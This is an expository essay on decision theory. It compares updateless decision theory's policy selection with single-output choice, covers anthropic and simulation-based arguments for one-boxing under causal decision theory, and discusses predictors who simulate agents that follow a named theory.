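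A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces "No-mega", a predictor who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. Suppose an agent that has met neither predictor has a probability p of meeting No-mega and a probability 1 − p of meeting the first predictor. A policy of paying then has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33 per cent.

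When the first predictor appears and asks for $100, an updateful agent can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent must still consider it because its answer also determines what No-mega would have given it. Some commenters dismissed this difficulty because one could just as easily imagine a third predictor who rewards payers and cancels out No-mega. That is a claim about the prior, and an agent with different prior beliefs could reject it. In Nesov's case, the prior contains a fair coin and one known predictor, so paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. If the prior already includes the knowledge that the coin landed tails, even an updateless agent keeps its $100.

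## Copies that gain only by choosing differently

In counterfactual mugging, the payoffs depend only on the answer the agent would give after losing the toss. Dai's first version of UDT handles this well, because the agent only has to find the best value for a single output. In February 2010 Dai described a problem in which the payoffs depend on two outputs together, and found that his theory could fail it. A predictor tells the agent that she has just copied it, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that it is copy 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

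People find this easy, since "number 1 takes A, number 2 takes B" is an obvious plan. Some of Dai's readers proposed their own plans, and he replied that they had missed the point. He wanted to know whether a general procedure could find the answer just by considering the logical dependence between the copies' choices.

### What one copy can infer about the other

On input "1", an agent following the first version compares S(1) = "A" with S(1) = "B". To value either option, it needs an estimate of what the same code returns on input "2". Suppose that it cares about the copies' combined winnings:

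| What the agent assumes about S(2) | Value of S(1) = "A" | Value of S(1) = "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Same as S(1) | $0 | $0 |
| Opposite of S(1) | $20 | $20 |
| "A" with probability p, whatever S(1) is | $20 × (1 − p) | $20 × p |

Dai considers the assumptions in the top two rows. Under each, the options tie, so the agent might as well return "A". The other copy reasons the same way and also returns "A", so they get nothing. If the copies assumed that their outputs would be opposite, each wrongly expected $20.

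Treating the other copy's choice as independent doesn't help either. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is more likely to choose A than B, copy 1 chooses B. Copy 2 has the same estimate of copy 1, so it also chooses B. The copies have different numbers, but nothing in the problem connects the number 1 with A rather than B. If each copy broke the tie by flipping its own coin, they would choose differently half the time and average $5 each.

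Dai had already run into a similar difficulty in *SSA and game theory* (2002). He concluded that copies of one person still need game theory when their choices interact, even though they have the same preferences.

One reply to the 2010 problem was that nothing in UDT requires the agent's mathematical intuition to treat the two numbers alike. Suppose it makes copy 1 certain that S(2) = "B" and copy 2 certain that S(1) = "A". Copy 1 then returns "A" and copy 2 returns "B", so each was right about the other. The forum member who proposed this also offered a test for acceptable intuitions. An intuition passes if it assigns certainty to the actual outcome and correctly predicts what would have happened if someone had altered one output and left the other alone. In Dai's problem, an agent with any intuition that passes this test wins the $20.

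A critic objected that mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for estimating consequences, not something a designer fits to each game. Two intuitions pass the test, one for each way of choosing differently, and the game gives no reason to prefer either. In other games, an intuition can pass the test and still lead to a poor result. For example, each copy might get $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. An intuition that makes each copy certain that the other will press button 1 passes, because a copy that switched alone would get nothing. Each copy then gets $100 when it could have had $200.

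### Choosing the whole policy

Dai's solution was to have the agent put its input aside and compare every policy it could follow:

| Policy | On input 1 | On input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | $0 |
| S2 | B | B | $0 |
| S3 | A | B | $10 |
| S4 | B | A | $10 |

S3 and S4 are equally good, so the agent takes whichever comes first in a fixed order. Both copies run the same code, so both choose S3. After choosing S3, each copy looks up its own number, and copy 1 returns "A" while copy 2 returns "B". The copies no longer return the same letter, as they did when the tie was between single actions, because the policy they share assigns them different letters.

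Dai called the revised theory UDT 1.1. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short write-up from 2011, sets the formulas for the two versions side by side. In this notation, Dai's original rule values each output Y on input X by

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to the combination of histories E. In UDT 1.1, the agent values each input-output map f by

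EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

It finds the map f* with the highest value and returns f*(X).

The input X does not appear in the second sum, so, as McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation. The revision also removes the question that the first version could not answer. If f is the policy S3, then f specifies what the code returns on "2", so M gives probability 1 to the history in which the copies win $20. If a predictor uses some method other than running the code, the agent still needs its mathematical intuition to estimate how the predictor's forecast depends on f.

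For this to work, both copies have to choose the policy using the same preferences and prior probabilities. In Dai's story the agent hears its number before it chooses, so it has to deliberate as if it had stored the number without reading it. If the numbers had already changed the copies' preferences or priors, the copies could rank the policies differently and pick incompatible ones.

Dai claimed only that the repair works for agents with the same source code and preferences. He later posed a harder game for two agents who are alike except in what they want. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. If they choose the same option, both get 0. Each agent would rather be the one that chooses D, and Dai could see no principled way for them to settle which one does. He suspected that logical dependence would not generally lead agents to a good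 and fair outcome, since it had not been enough even for two copies with the same goal. They might need an explicit rule for merging their preferences.

### Keeping the prior and choosing a policy

UDT 1.1 differs from ordinary decision theory in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent doesn't update on its observation, and it chooses a whole policy. Dai's first version has only the first feature. On input "1", the agent keeps its prior probabilities for all the world-programs but can still lose the $20. Updating wouldn't change this result, because both copies exist in the same world and learning "I am number 1" rules out no world-program.

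An agent could also have the second feature without the first. Suppose that it conditions its probabilities on what it has seen, and then chooses the best policy for its code by those new probabilities. Two such copies would still find S3 and S4 tied for best and would both pick S3. But after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging, this agent would see that every policy of paying now costs it $100, and would refuse. If all four kinds of agent recognise that their copies and predictors run the same code, they compare as follows:

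| | Counterfactual mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, chooses one output | Refuses | Can get nothing |
| Updates, chooses a policy | Refuses | $10 each |
| Keeps its prior, chooses one output (UDT, first version) | Pays | Can get nothing |
| Keeps its prior, chooses a policy (UDT 1.1) | Pays | $10 each |

MacDermott and colleagues also treat these as separate steps. They argue that, to act as it would ideally have precommitted, an agent must both choose its decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations. They prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy-selection" because choosing a policy while still conditioning isn't enough. The numbered copies seem to be the kind of problem they found hard to construct, in which an agent that conditions acts differently if it chooses its rule instead of its action. However, their formal framework is limited to settings with a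 single decision variable.

The two features are easy to confuse because in many problems the best value for one output doesn't depend on the others. With transparent boxes, returning "one box" on seeing a full box is better by about $979,000 whatever the agent would do on seeing an empty one. In Dai's urn example, the agent's total score is a sum of separate terms, one for each draw, so the agent can find the best policy by improving one answer at a time. But with the numbered copies, A is the best output on "1" only if the output on "2" is B.

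### Timeless and functional agents

Dai thought TDT probably had the same fault, but said he did not understand the theory well enough to be sure. A computation in Yudkowsky's sense has fixed inputs, so copies with different numbers carry out different computations. If the diagram gives each computation its own node, with no arrow between them, a timeless agent that sets its own node learns nothing about the other. It is left with the bottom row of the first table, and both copies make the same choice. If a single node with the values "A" and "B" represents both computations, either setting gives both copies the same letter and they win nothing.

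A timeless agent succeeds if the possible values of its node are the four policies and it breaks ties in a fixed order. The 2010 paper doesn't specify this, but nothing in its approach rules it out. The agent still wouldn't be updateless, so it would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

The published equation for FDT has the same gap, because an agent evaluating "A" on input "1" needs its graph to supply the output on "2". In the footnote where Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer comparing policies, they add that this matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the problems their paper covers. They don't give an example, but the numbered copies fit the description. MacDermott and colleagues warn that choosing a single action, as the published rule does, is not the same as updating. The rule belongs beside Dai's first version in the third row of the table above.

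### Predictors that run the agent more than once

The same difficulty can arise with only one real agent if a predictor runs the agent's code on several inputs and combines the results. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent sees the number 1 or the number 2 before it faces the boxes in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already run the agent's code on both numbers, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if the code's output was to take only that box in exactly one of the two runs.

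| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Take one box on either number | $0 |
| Take both boxes on either number | $1,000 |
| Take one box on one number and both on the other | $1,000,500 |

An agent following the first version of UDT might assume that it gives the same output on both numbers. It then takes both boxes whichever number it sees and gets $1,000. If it assumes that its outputs differ, its two options tie at $1,000,500. A fixed rule for breaking ties between actions then makes it choose the same action on both numbers, so it gets $1,000 or nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies, which specify an action for each number, and picks one of the two worth $1,000,500.

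MacDermott and colleagues describe predicting an agent's response to one observation as a special case of predicting its decision rule. In Drescher's problem, the predictor needs only the agent's response to a full box. In this example she needs two responses, and the agent must choose them together because the amount she pays depends on the combination. If she ran the code on both numbers but paid separately for each result, the agent could choose one output at a time.

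An agent choosing a policy for its own code also faces a different problem from a programmer choosing which program to write. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, an agent learns that the predictor ran the agent's own code on the same input, which seems to favour taking one box. But a programmer who writes the code beforehand does better with a program that always takes both boxes. The probability that the predictor runs a given program doesn't depend on which program she writes, so she treats the contents of the box as outside her control. An agent using UDT 1.1 instead evaluates each policy by supposing that its code follows that policy everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor.

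### The number of policies

Choosing among whole policies can take a lot of computation. With n possible inputs and k possible actions, there are k^n policies, because a policy can assign any of the k actions to each input. The numbered copies have two inputs and two actions, which gives 2² = 4 policies. With two actions, 10 inputs give 1,024 policies and 100 inputs give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if the string holding all the agent's memories and sensory input were only 20 bits long, it would have 1,048,576 possible values, and the number of policies with two actions would have more than 315,000 digits.

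An agent following the first version compares only k outputs when an input arrives. If the payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one output, the agent can find the best policy this way, and working out the answers for all n inputs in advance takes only n × k evaluations. It can also ignore any input on which its response would make no difference. But the agent needs to know that a problem has this structure before it can take the shortcut, and a predictor who combines the agent's answers to several inputs can remove that structure. McAllister has the agent search a specified set of maps that it might be implementing, and this set need not contain every possible map. A smaller set takes less computation to search, but if it left out both S3 and S4, the numbered copies would again get nothing.

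## Reasoning as if one might be the predictor's simulation

A causal agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor made her forecast by running a copy of the agent, the copy's choice determined the contents. An agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy cannot be sure that its choice has no effect on them. It can therefore take one box even if it updates on everything it observes and counts only causal effects.

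Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the sum for a predictor who never errs. The agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of one half that it is the copy. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The gain from taking one box is therefore

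½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff even at a much lower credence, as long as the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that it is the copy.

Aaronson proposed reasoning as if one might be the predictor's simulation in his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, pointed out that people facing such a predictor cannot know that they are not her simulation.

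The argument depends above all on what the copy wants. Nobody pays the copy, so it has a reason to take one box only if it cares about the real agent's money. If each instance wants money only for itself, the agent takes both boxes, because doing so gets it $1,000 more if it is the real agent and makes no difference to what it gets if it is the copy. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving every instance the same goal, the payoff at the end of the game.

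The copy must also have the same evidence as the agent. If the real room has a window and the simulated one does not, an agent that sees a window knows it is real and takes both boxes. It must also be possible, for all the agent knows, that it is the copy. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) relies here on functionalism, the view that anything carrying out the right processes has a mind. On that view, a simulated person is conscious and has the same experience as a real one. Neal acknowledges that one might object that this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem, since the person choosing may be causing the prediction. If the case is allowed, he thinks causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box.

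### A predictor who is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor who is 75 per cent accurate. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. In their model, the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box with a probability of one half. If it lands tails, she runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the million three times in four, as the problem requires.

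The question of how confident the agent should now be that it is the copy has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and between the two wakings they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

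"Halfers" answer one half, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin fell, so waking gives her no new information. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of all her wakings would follow heads. Neal's 2006 paper calls the arguments for one third conclusive, and reaches that answer by having Beauty condition on the fact that someone has exactly her present memories. This is nearly twice as likely if she wakes twice and the wakings differ in small details. His approach doesn't seem to help with a perfect copy, though, because a copy with exactly the same input would have exactly the same memories.

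In the 75 per cent game, the agent could be in any of three positions:

| Position | Halfing | Thirding | Effect of taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, at the real boxes | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, at the real boxes | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, in the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

The causal gain from taking one box is $249,250 under halfing and $332,667 under thirding, so the agent takes one box either way. But only the thirder's figure gives the ex ante gain when multiplied by the expected number of instances of the agent. There is one instance on heads and two on tails, an average of 1.5, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, allowing for rounding. This works because thirding gives each position a credence in proportion to the number of instances expected there. Multiplying by 1.5 recovers those numbers, which are half an instance in the simulation and one at the real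 boxes. Adding up what the instances in each position cause then gives the ex ante gain.

The same holds for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, if she runs a copy with probability 0.98 and otherwise guesses. The thirder's causal gain from one-boxing is about $494,444. Multiplying this by the 1.98 expected instances gives $979,000, which is the difference between the expected payoffs of one-boxing ($990,000) and two-boxing ($11,000).

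Halfing and thirding can lead to different choices when the prizes are closer in size. If the clear box holds $400,000 and the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking one box and $650,000 for taking both. A thirder calculates an expected gain of $66,667 from taking one box rather than both, while a halfer calculates an expected loss of $50,000 and so takes both.

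The halfer's answer also depends on whether the predictor runs a simulation and ignores the result, which seems irrelevant. If the predictor runs the copy on heads too, but still fills the box at random, her forecasts are exactly as good as before. But there are now two instances however the coin falls, so halfers and thirders both give a credence of one half to being the copy. With $400,000 in the clear box, taking one box now gains $50,000 by either method, so the halfer switches from two boxes to one.

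### Counting the copies once

An evidential agent needs the other rule. It treats its choice as evidence about what every instance does, so it already counts the copy's contribution when it evaluates the tails case. In the original 75 per cent game, taking one box appears to gain:

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| EDT | **$499,000** | $665,667 |

The evidential halfer calculates the ex ante value directly. The evidential thirder counts the copy twice, once by treating the choices as linked and again by giving extra weight to the case with more instances. With $600,000 in the clear box, the thirder would take one box, although taking both is worth $100,000 more when judged in advance. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post, lists this kind of double-counting among the usual objections to being an evidential thirder, along with accepting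 sets of bets at different times that are certain to lose money overall, and argues that these objections are not decisive.

Another response, taken in anthropic decision theory, is to stop looking for the right credence and work out what linked instances should decide together. This depends on whether they are selfish or care about each other. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest expected total over all her wakings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because she wins twice on tails and loses once on heads. If she wants the largest average per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halfer in the second, without holding either view about the coin.

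In the predictor's game only the real agent is paid, so an agent of this kind compares $750,000 with $251,000 and takes one box. An updateless agent makes the same choice. Cooper and colleagues' proposal is distinctive because its agent still asks, as a causal agent does, where it is and what it can bring about from there.

### When the mugger calls

The same reasoning can persuade an updateful causal agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads to those who would have paid. Suppose that she makes her forecast only if the coin lands heads, by running a copy and telling it that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because there is one such instance either way. Paying is worth

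½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

which is the ex ante value. If she runs the copy before tossing the coin, there are 1.5 expected instances again. A thirder then values paying at $3,300, and 1.5 × $3,300 is $4,950. A halfer values it at $4,975.

The agent pays because it doubts what it has heard and thinks the coin may really have landed heads. Nesov stipulated that the predictor never lies, and if she is also honest with the copies she runs, an agent that hears "tails" can rule out heads and will keep its $100. The possibility of being a simulation therefore gives the updateful agent a reason to pay in some versions of the problem, but unlike an updateless agent's reason, it disappears once the agent learns which instance it is.

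### The forgetful driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved the central theorem in a 1997 paper about forgetful agents. Their best-known example is a driver who comes to two identical exits and, at each, cannot remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He cannot plan to take only the second exit, because the same plan would make him take the first. He can only choose a probability p of driving on at each exit. His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3.

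When he reaches an exit, does he still want to follow this policy? He always comes to the first exit and comes to the second two-thirds of the time, so by the thirder's rule he is at the first with credence 3/5 and at the second with credence 2/5:

- Leaving the road is worth ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, because he then follows his policy at the second, and 1 at the second. The average is ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6.

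The two actions tie, so he has no reason to change his policy. Cooper and colleagues call such a policy *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it might produce is causally best if the agent follows the same policy everywhere else. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that when all the linked choices belong to exact copies of one agent, or to one agent who forgets, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under this rule. In 2016 Jessica Taylor stated a similar result for agents without memory, that CDT permits every policy UDT recommends if the agent assigns credence as a thirder does.

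The converse is false. If the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, he should always drive on. But a driver who expects to take any exit he reaches is certain that he is at the first one. If he drove on just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he takes the first exit and gets 1.

### What causal decision theory permits

Many predictors are not copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor by a *dependence function*, which gives the probabilities of the predictor's possible forecasts for every policy the agent might have. For the 75 per cent predictor, the probability of a full box is ¼ + ½p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. They ask when a predictor could be replaced by someone who runs a fixed number of copies of the agent, looks only at what they do, and acts on the results,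 perhaps with some randomness. Their answer is that it must be possible to write the function as a polynomial in the probabilities of all the available actions, with no negative coefficients.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. A drug stops Theodora from forming memories, and she makes her choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

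1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in just this way if she ran three copies of Dorothea each time, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six copies and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position assigns credence 6/7 to being one of Theodora's copies.

Under these beliefs, CDT permits three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
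|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available and the second is the worst. This follows from a theorem that Cooper and colleagues prove for all problems of this kind. CDT permits exactly those policies from which a small shift towards any action brings no first-order gain in ex ante value. The best policy always meets this condition. A policy at a smooth minimum of ex ante value also meets it, because small shifts there make no first-order difference. Dorothea then regards her two actions as equally good and may as well go on mixing them. A causal agent can therefore follow the ex ante optimal policy without regret, but the theorem gives it no way to find that policy.

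MacAskill's bomb makes the difference vivid. Suppose that the predictor's copy saw the bomb and the note, and that the agent reasons as a thirder:

- An agent that expects to pay $100 for Right thinks it is about equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. Switching to Left would save $100 if it is the copy and kill it if it is real. It pays.
- An agent that expects to take Left is almost certain that it is the copy, since a real agent with this policy sees a bomb once in a trillion trillion cases. Switching to Right would cause the predictor to set a bomb, which the real agent would then take. It stays with Left.

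CDT permits both policies, and the agent's expectation about itself decides between them, whereas an updateless agent compares them directly.

Copies can also make it worthwhile to randomise. Neal's 2026 paper finds this for a predictor who runs several unreliable simulations to improve her forecast. The reason is easier to see if she runs three perfect copies of the agent and follows the majority. The agent can then take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, with almost no risk that two of the copies also take both. With the usual prizes, this earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

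Cooper and colleagues offer two extensions for dependence functions that no fixed number of copies can reproduce. If the function is continuous, they approximate it with more and more copies, and some sequence of permitted policies approaches the ex ante optimal ones. If it is also differentiable, the agent needs no imaginary copies. It weights each thing that depends on its policy by how strongly it responds to small changes in the policy, and uses the weights as credences. They call this "Generalised Generalised Thirding" and prove that, with this method, CDT again permits every ex ante optimal policy.

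### Poisoned wine and shared dice

If the predictor's response is discontinuous, no choice of credences can make the optimal policy ratifiable for a causal agent. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who poisons a bottle of wine if he predicts any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The only optimal policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is instead the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. So it prefers to drink, and the optimal policy is not ratifiable.

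They show that this defeats every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent exists, the agent must give some credence to being that copy and treat its choice as affecting what the copy does. Second, the agent must give no credence to situations that never arise under its policy.

The other failure concerns randomness. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents scenarios in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money. Cooper and colleagues adapt one of them. The agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has run a copy of the agent and put $3 in the box that the copy did not take. If the copy took neither, the predictor put the $3 in one of the boxes at random.

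If the agent and its copy toss separate coins, choosing a box at random is worth ½ × $3 − $1 = 50 cents, and CDT with thirding recommends it. If they share a coin, they always make the same choice, so any box the agent takes is empty and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither reasons that, if it is real, each box has an even chance of holding $3 and is worth $1.50. If it is the copy, its choice affects only the contents of boxes that the real agent won't take. So it pays $1 for a box. CDT with thirding fails here because the agent varies one instance's choice while holding the other's fixed, even though the two choices can never differ.

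### One influence at a time

Timeless decision theory also treats the prediction as depending on the agent's decision, but by a different mechanism. Cooper and colleagues contrast the two mechanisms in a footnote. An agent that might be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real choice, but never both, whereas a timeless agent sets the result of its computation, which determines both. Against a perfect predictor, the agent that might be a simulation therefore expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box instead of both, and the timeless agent expects to gain $999,000.

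A timeless agent that knows it is the real one still takes one box, because the prediction came from the same computation as its choice. It doesn't need to care about anyone else's money or wonder whether simulations have experiences. In the game with the shared coin, it can see that both instances would take the same empty box, so it keeps its dollar. An advantage of the causal agent's approach is that it avoids logically impossible suppositions, since the agent only has to imagine acting differently in one place.

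### Predictions made without a copy

This reasoning is easiest to accept when the predictor actually runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even when the predictor runs no copy. They say that whether an agent could be a certain thing may depend only on how that thing behaves. If the agent believes that a prediction will match its action exactly, perhaps it should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

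Letting an agent identify with instances whose observations differ from its own has a practical purpose. Suppose the twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. An agent that sees it is wearing red shoes knows that it is not the twin in blue ones. If it can identify only with instances that see what it sees, it will defect, even though the colour of its shoes does not affect how either twin reasons.

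In his 2026 paper, Neal argues that a predictor with present-day technology could use statistical patterns to predict choices accurately enough for EDT to recommend one box, without copying anyone's thoughts. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such cases. He thinks one-boxing is rational only when the predictor is nearly perfect, which he believes requires simulating the participant's thoughts. On this view, CDT gives the right answer in every version, and the apparent dispute between theories becomes a question about how the predictor works.

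The claim that near-perfect prediction needs a simulation is somewhat plausible, because a person could decide by any rule, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A predictor who is never wrong about anyone would therefore seem to need to know everything each person knows. But the first reader to reply to Aaronson's post doubted that prediction requires complete emulation, which seems fair for agents that reason in simple ways. If a predictor forecast two boxes merely by working through the dominance argument, it is hard to see what part of that work the agent could mistake for its own experience.

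The mathematics does not settle the matter, because the credences are not unique. Anyone who can model a predictor with three copies can also use four and ignore the fourth. Adding the fourth copy raises the agent's credence in being a copy and lowers the effect of each copy, but the permitted policies stay the same. This is fine if the credences are a device for reaching good policies, but awkward if they are beliefs about where the agent is, since nothing about the predictor makes one set of numbers correct.

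Identifying with every such dependence is also a problem for anyone who wants to both take one box and chew gum. Cooper and colleagues use an evidential measure of success, the expected payoff conditional on the agent's policy, and deliberately leave open how the dependence arises. If an agent's decision to chew is still evidence that it carries the harmful gene, then under their method the agent gives some credence to being the gene and does not chew.

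## A predictor that simulated an agent using a named theory

In the problems so far, the predictor forecast the choice of the agent that would face the boxes. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post, contains two problems in which she instead simulates an agent that follows TDT, then offers the choice to an agent that may follow any theory. In both problems, agents that follow other theories do better than the timeless agent. If she simulates an updateless agent instead, the updateless agent does worse than the others in the same way.

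### An extra $1,000

The first problem uses Newcomb's two boxes. The predictor, who is always truthful, says that she has presented this problem to a simulated agent running TDT. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if it took both. She doesn't reveal what the agent chose.

A timeless agent treats its own choice and the simulated agent's choice as results of one computation. It gets $1,000,000 if the result is "one box" and $1,000 if the result is "both boxes", so it takes one box. A causal agent takes both boxes by the usual dominance argument, but this time the opaque box is full, so the agent gets $1,001,000. An evidential agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it also takes both boxes. The gap between the timeless agent's payoff and the others'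 grows with the amount in the clear box. If that box holds $999,000, the timeless agent still gets $1,000,000 and the others get $1,999,000.

The timeless agent can follow the winners' reasoning, which goes like this:

1. The simulated agent took one box, so the opaque box is full.
2. Nothing can change the contents now.
3. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,001,000.

But the simulated agent heard the same announcement and follows the same theory. If this reasoning led the timeless agent to take both boxes, it would have led the simulated agent to do the same, and step 1 would be false. Adding an exception to TDT for this problem would not help, because an agent simulated with the amended theory would have the same exception. Randomising doesn't help either. If the timeless agent takes one box with probability p, and the simulated agent independently does the same, the expected payoff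 is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is highest when p is 1.

The TDT agent might also consider rewriting itself to follow CDT. One commenter objected that the simulated agent would do the same, leaving the box empty. The objection holds if the simulation includes the chance to rewrite. But if the predictor always simulates a fixed copy of TDT, an agent that hears about the game in advance gains $1,000 by switching to CDT before it starts. This is awkward for TDT, whose followers were not supposed to need to rewrite themselves.

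### Ten boxes

The second problem has ten numbered boxes. One contains $1,000,000, and the agent may take exactly one box. The predictor ran many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she chose the one with the lowest number.

The predictor puts the money in the box that a timeless agent is least likely to take, so the agent's chance of winning equals the smallest of its ten probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the smallest is at most one tenth, and it reaches one tenth only if they are all equal. The agent therefore does best by choosing each box with equal probability, for an expected payoff of $100,000. All ten boxes are then tied, so the predictor puts the money in box 1. An agent of another kind that can follow this argument takes box 1 and gets the full $1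 million.

The timeless agent also knows that the money is in box 1 if it takes each box with equal probability. But if it acts on this knowledge by raising its probability of taking box 1 to 19 per cent and lowering the others to 9 per cent each, the simulated agent does so too. The money is then in box 2, and the timeless agent's chance of winning falls to 9 per cent. If it always takes box 1, it never wins. With a hundred boxes, its best chance would be one in a hundred, while the other agent would still win every time.

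Randomising is a normal response to someone who is trying to guess your choice. For example, people should choose a safe's combination at random if a thief will try the one he expects. An onlooker usually can't guess the combination either, but here the rule for ties guarantees the onlooker a win.

One commenter suggested that the predictor estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. The box chosen least often would then vary by chance, and every agent would have a one-in-ten chance of finding the money. The predictor could avoid this by examining the simulated agent's code and proving that the probabilities are equal, or by treating small differences in the sample as ties. The second method would let the timeless agent take box 1 slightly more often than the other boxes and win slightly more than a tenth of the time.

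### Simulating an updateless agent

Suppose the predictor simulates a UDT agent instead. A program for the two-box problem might look like this, where S is the simulated agent's code, A is the code of the agent in the room, and X is the announcement:

```
box = 1000000 if S(X) == "one box" else 0
if A(X) == "one box":
    payoff = box
else:
    payoff = box + 1000
```

If A is the same code as S, returning "one box" yields $1,000,000 and returning "both boxes" yields $1,000, so the updateless agent takes one box. If A is a causal agent's code, it returns "both boxes" and gets $1,001,000.

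Not updating doesn't help the agent, because it has observed nothing that would change its probabilities. Unlike counterfactual mugging, this problem has no branch that an agent that updates would rule out. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help either, since the real and simulated agents receive the same input.

In the ten-box problem, an updateless agent also needs random numbers independent of the simulation's. Dai's original procedure returns one definite output. If that output is always the same box, the predictor never puts the money there and the agent wins nothing. With independent random numbers, the agent wins a tenth of the time, like the timeless agent.

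A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out that the ten-box problem can target any theory. Someone could add a rule to the theory for its own version of the problem, but the predictor could then simulate an agent that follows the new rule. Other commenters compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a mathematician adds an unprovable sentence to a system of arithmetic as a new axiom, the enlarged system has another unprovable sentence. The comparison is suggestive, but none of the commenters turned it into a theorem about decision theories.

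If the predictor simulates a CDT agent in the two-box problem, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty. No other theory does better than CDT in this version, but only because the simulated agent's choice has limited every agent to $1,000. In the ten-box problem, a CDT agent has no stable choice. If it expects to choose at random, it infers that the money is in box 1 and wants to take that box. But if it expects to take box 1, it infers that the money is in box 2.

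### Payoffs that depend only on decisions

Defenders of TDT can reply that these problems are unfair. A problem is clearly unfair if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever she detects that an agent runs TDT, because the result is then no evidence of how well TDT agents choose. The 2012 problems are less obviously unfair, because the predictor announces the same rule to everyone and never examines the agent in the room.

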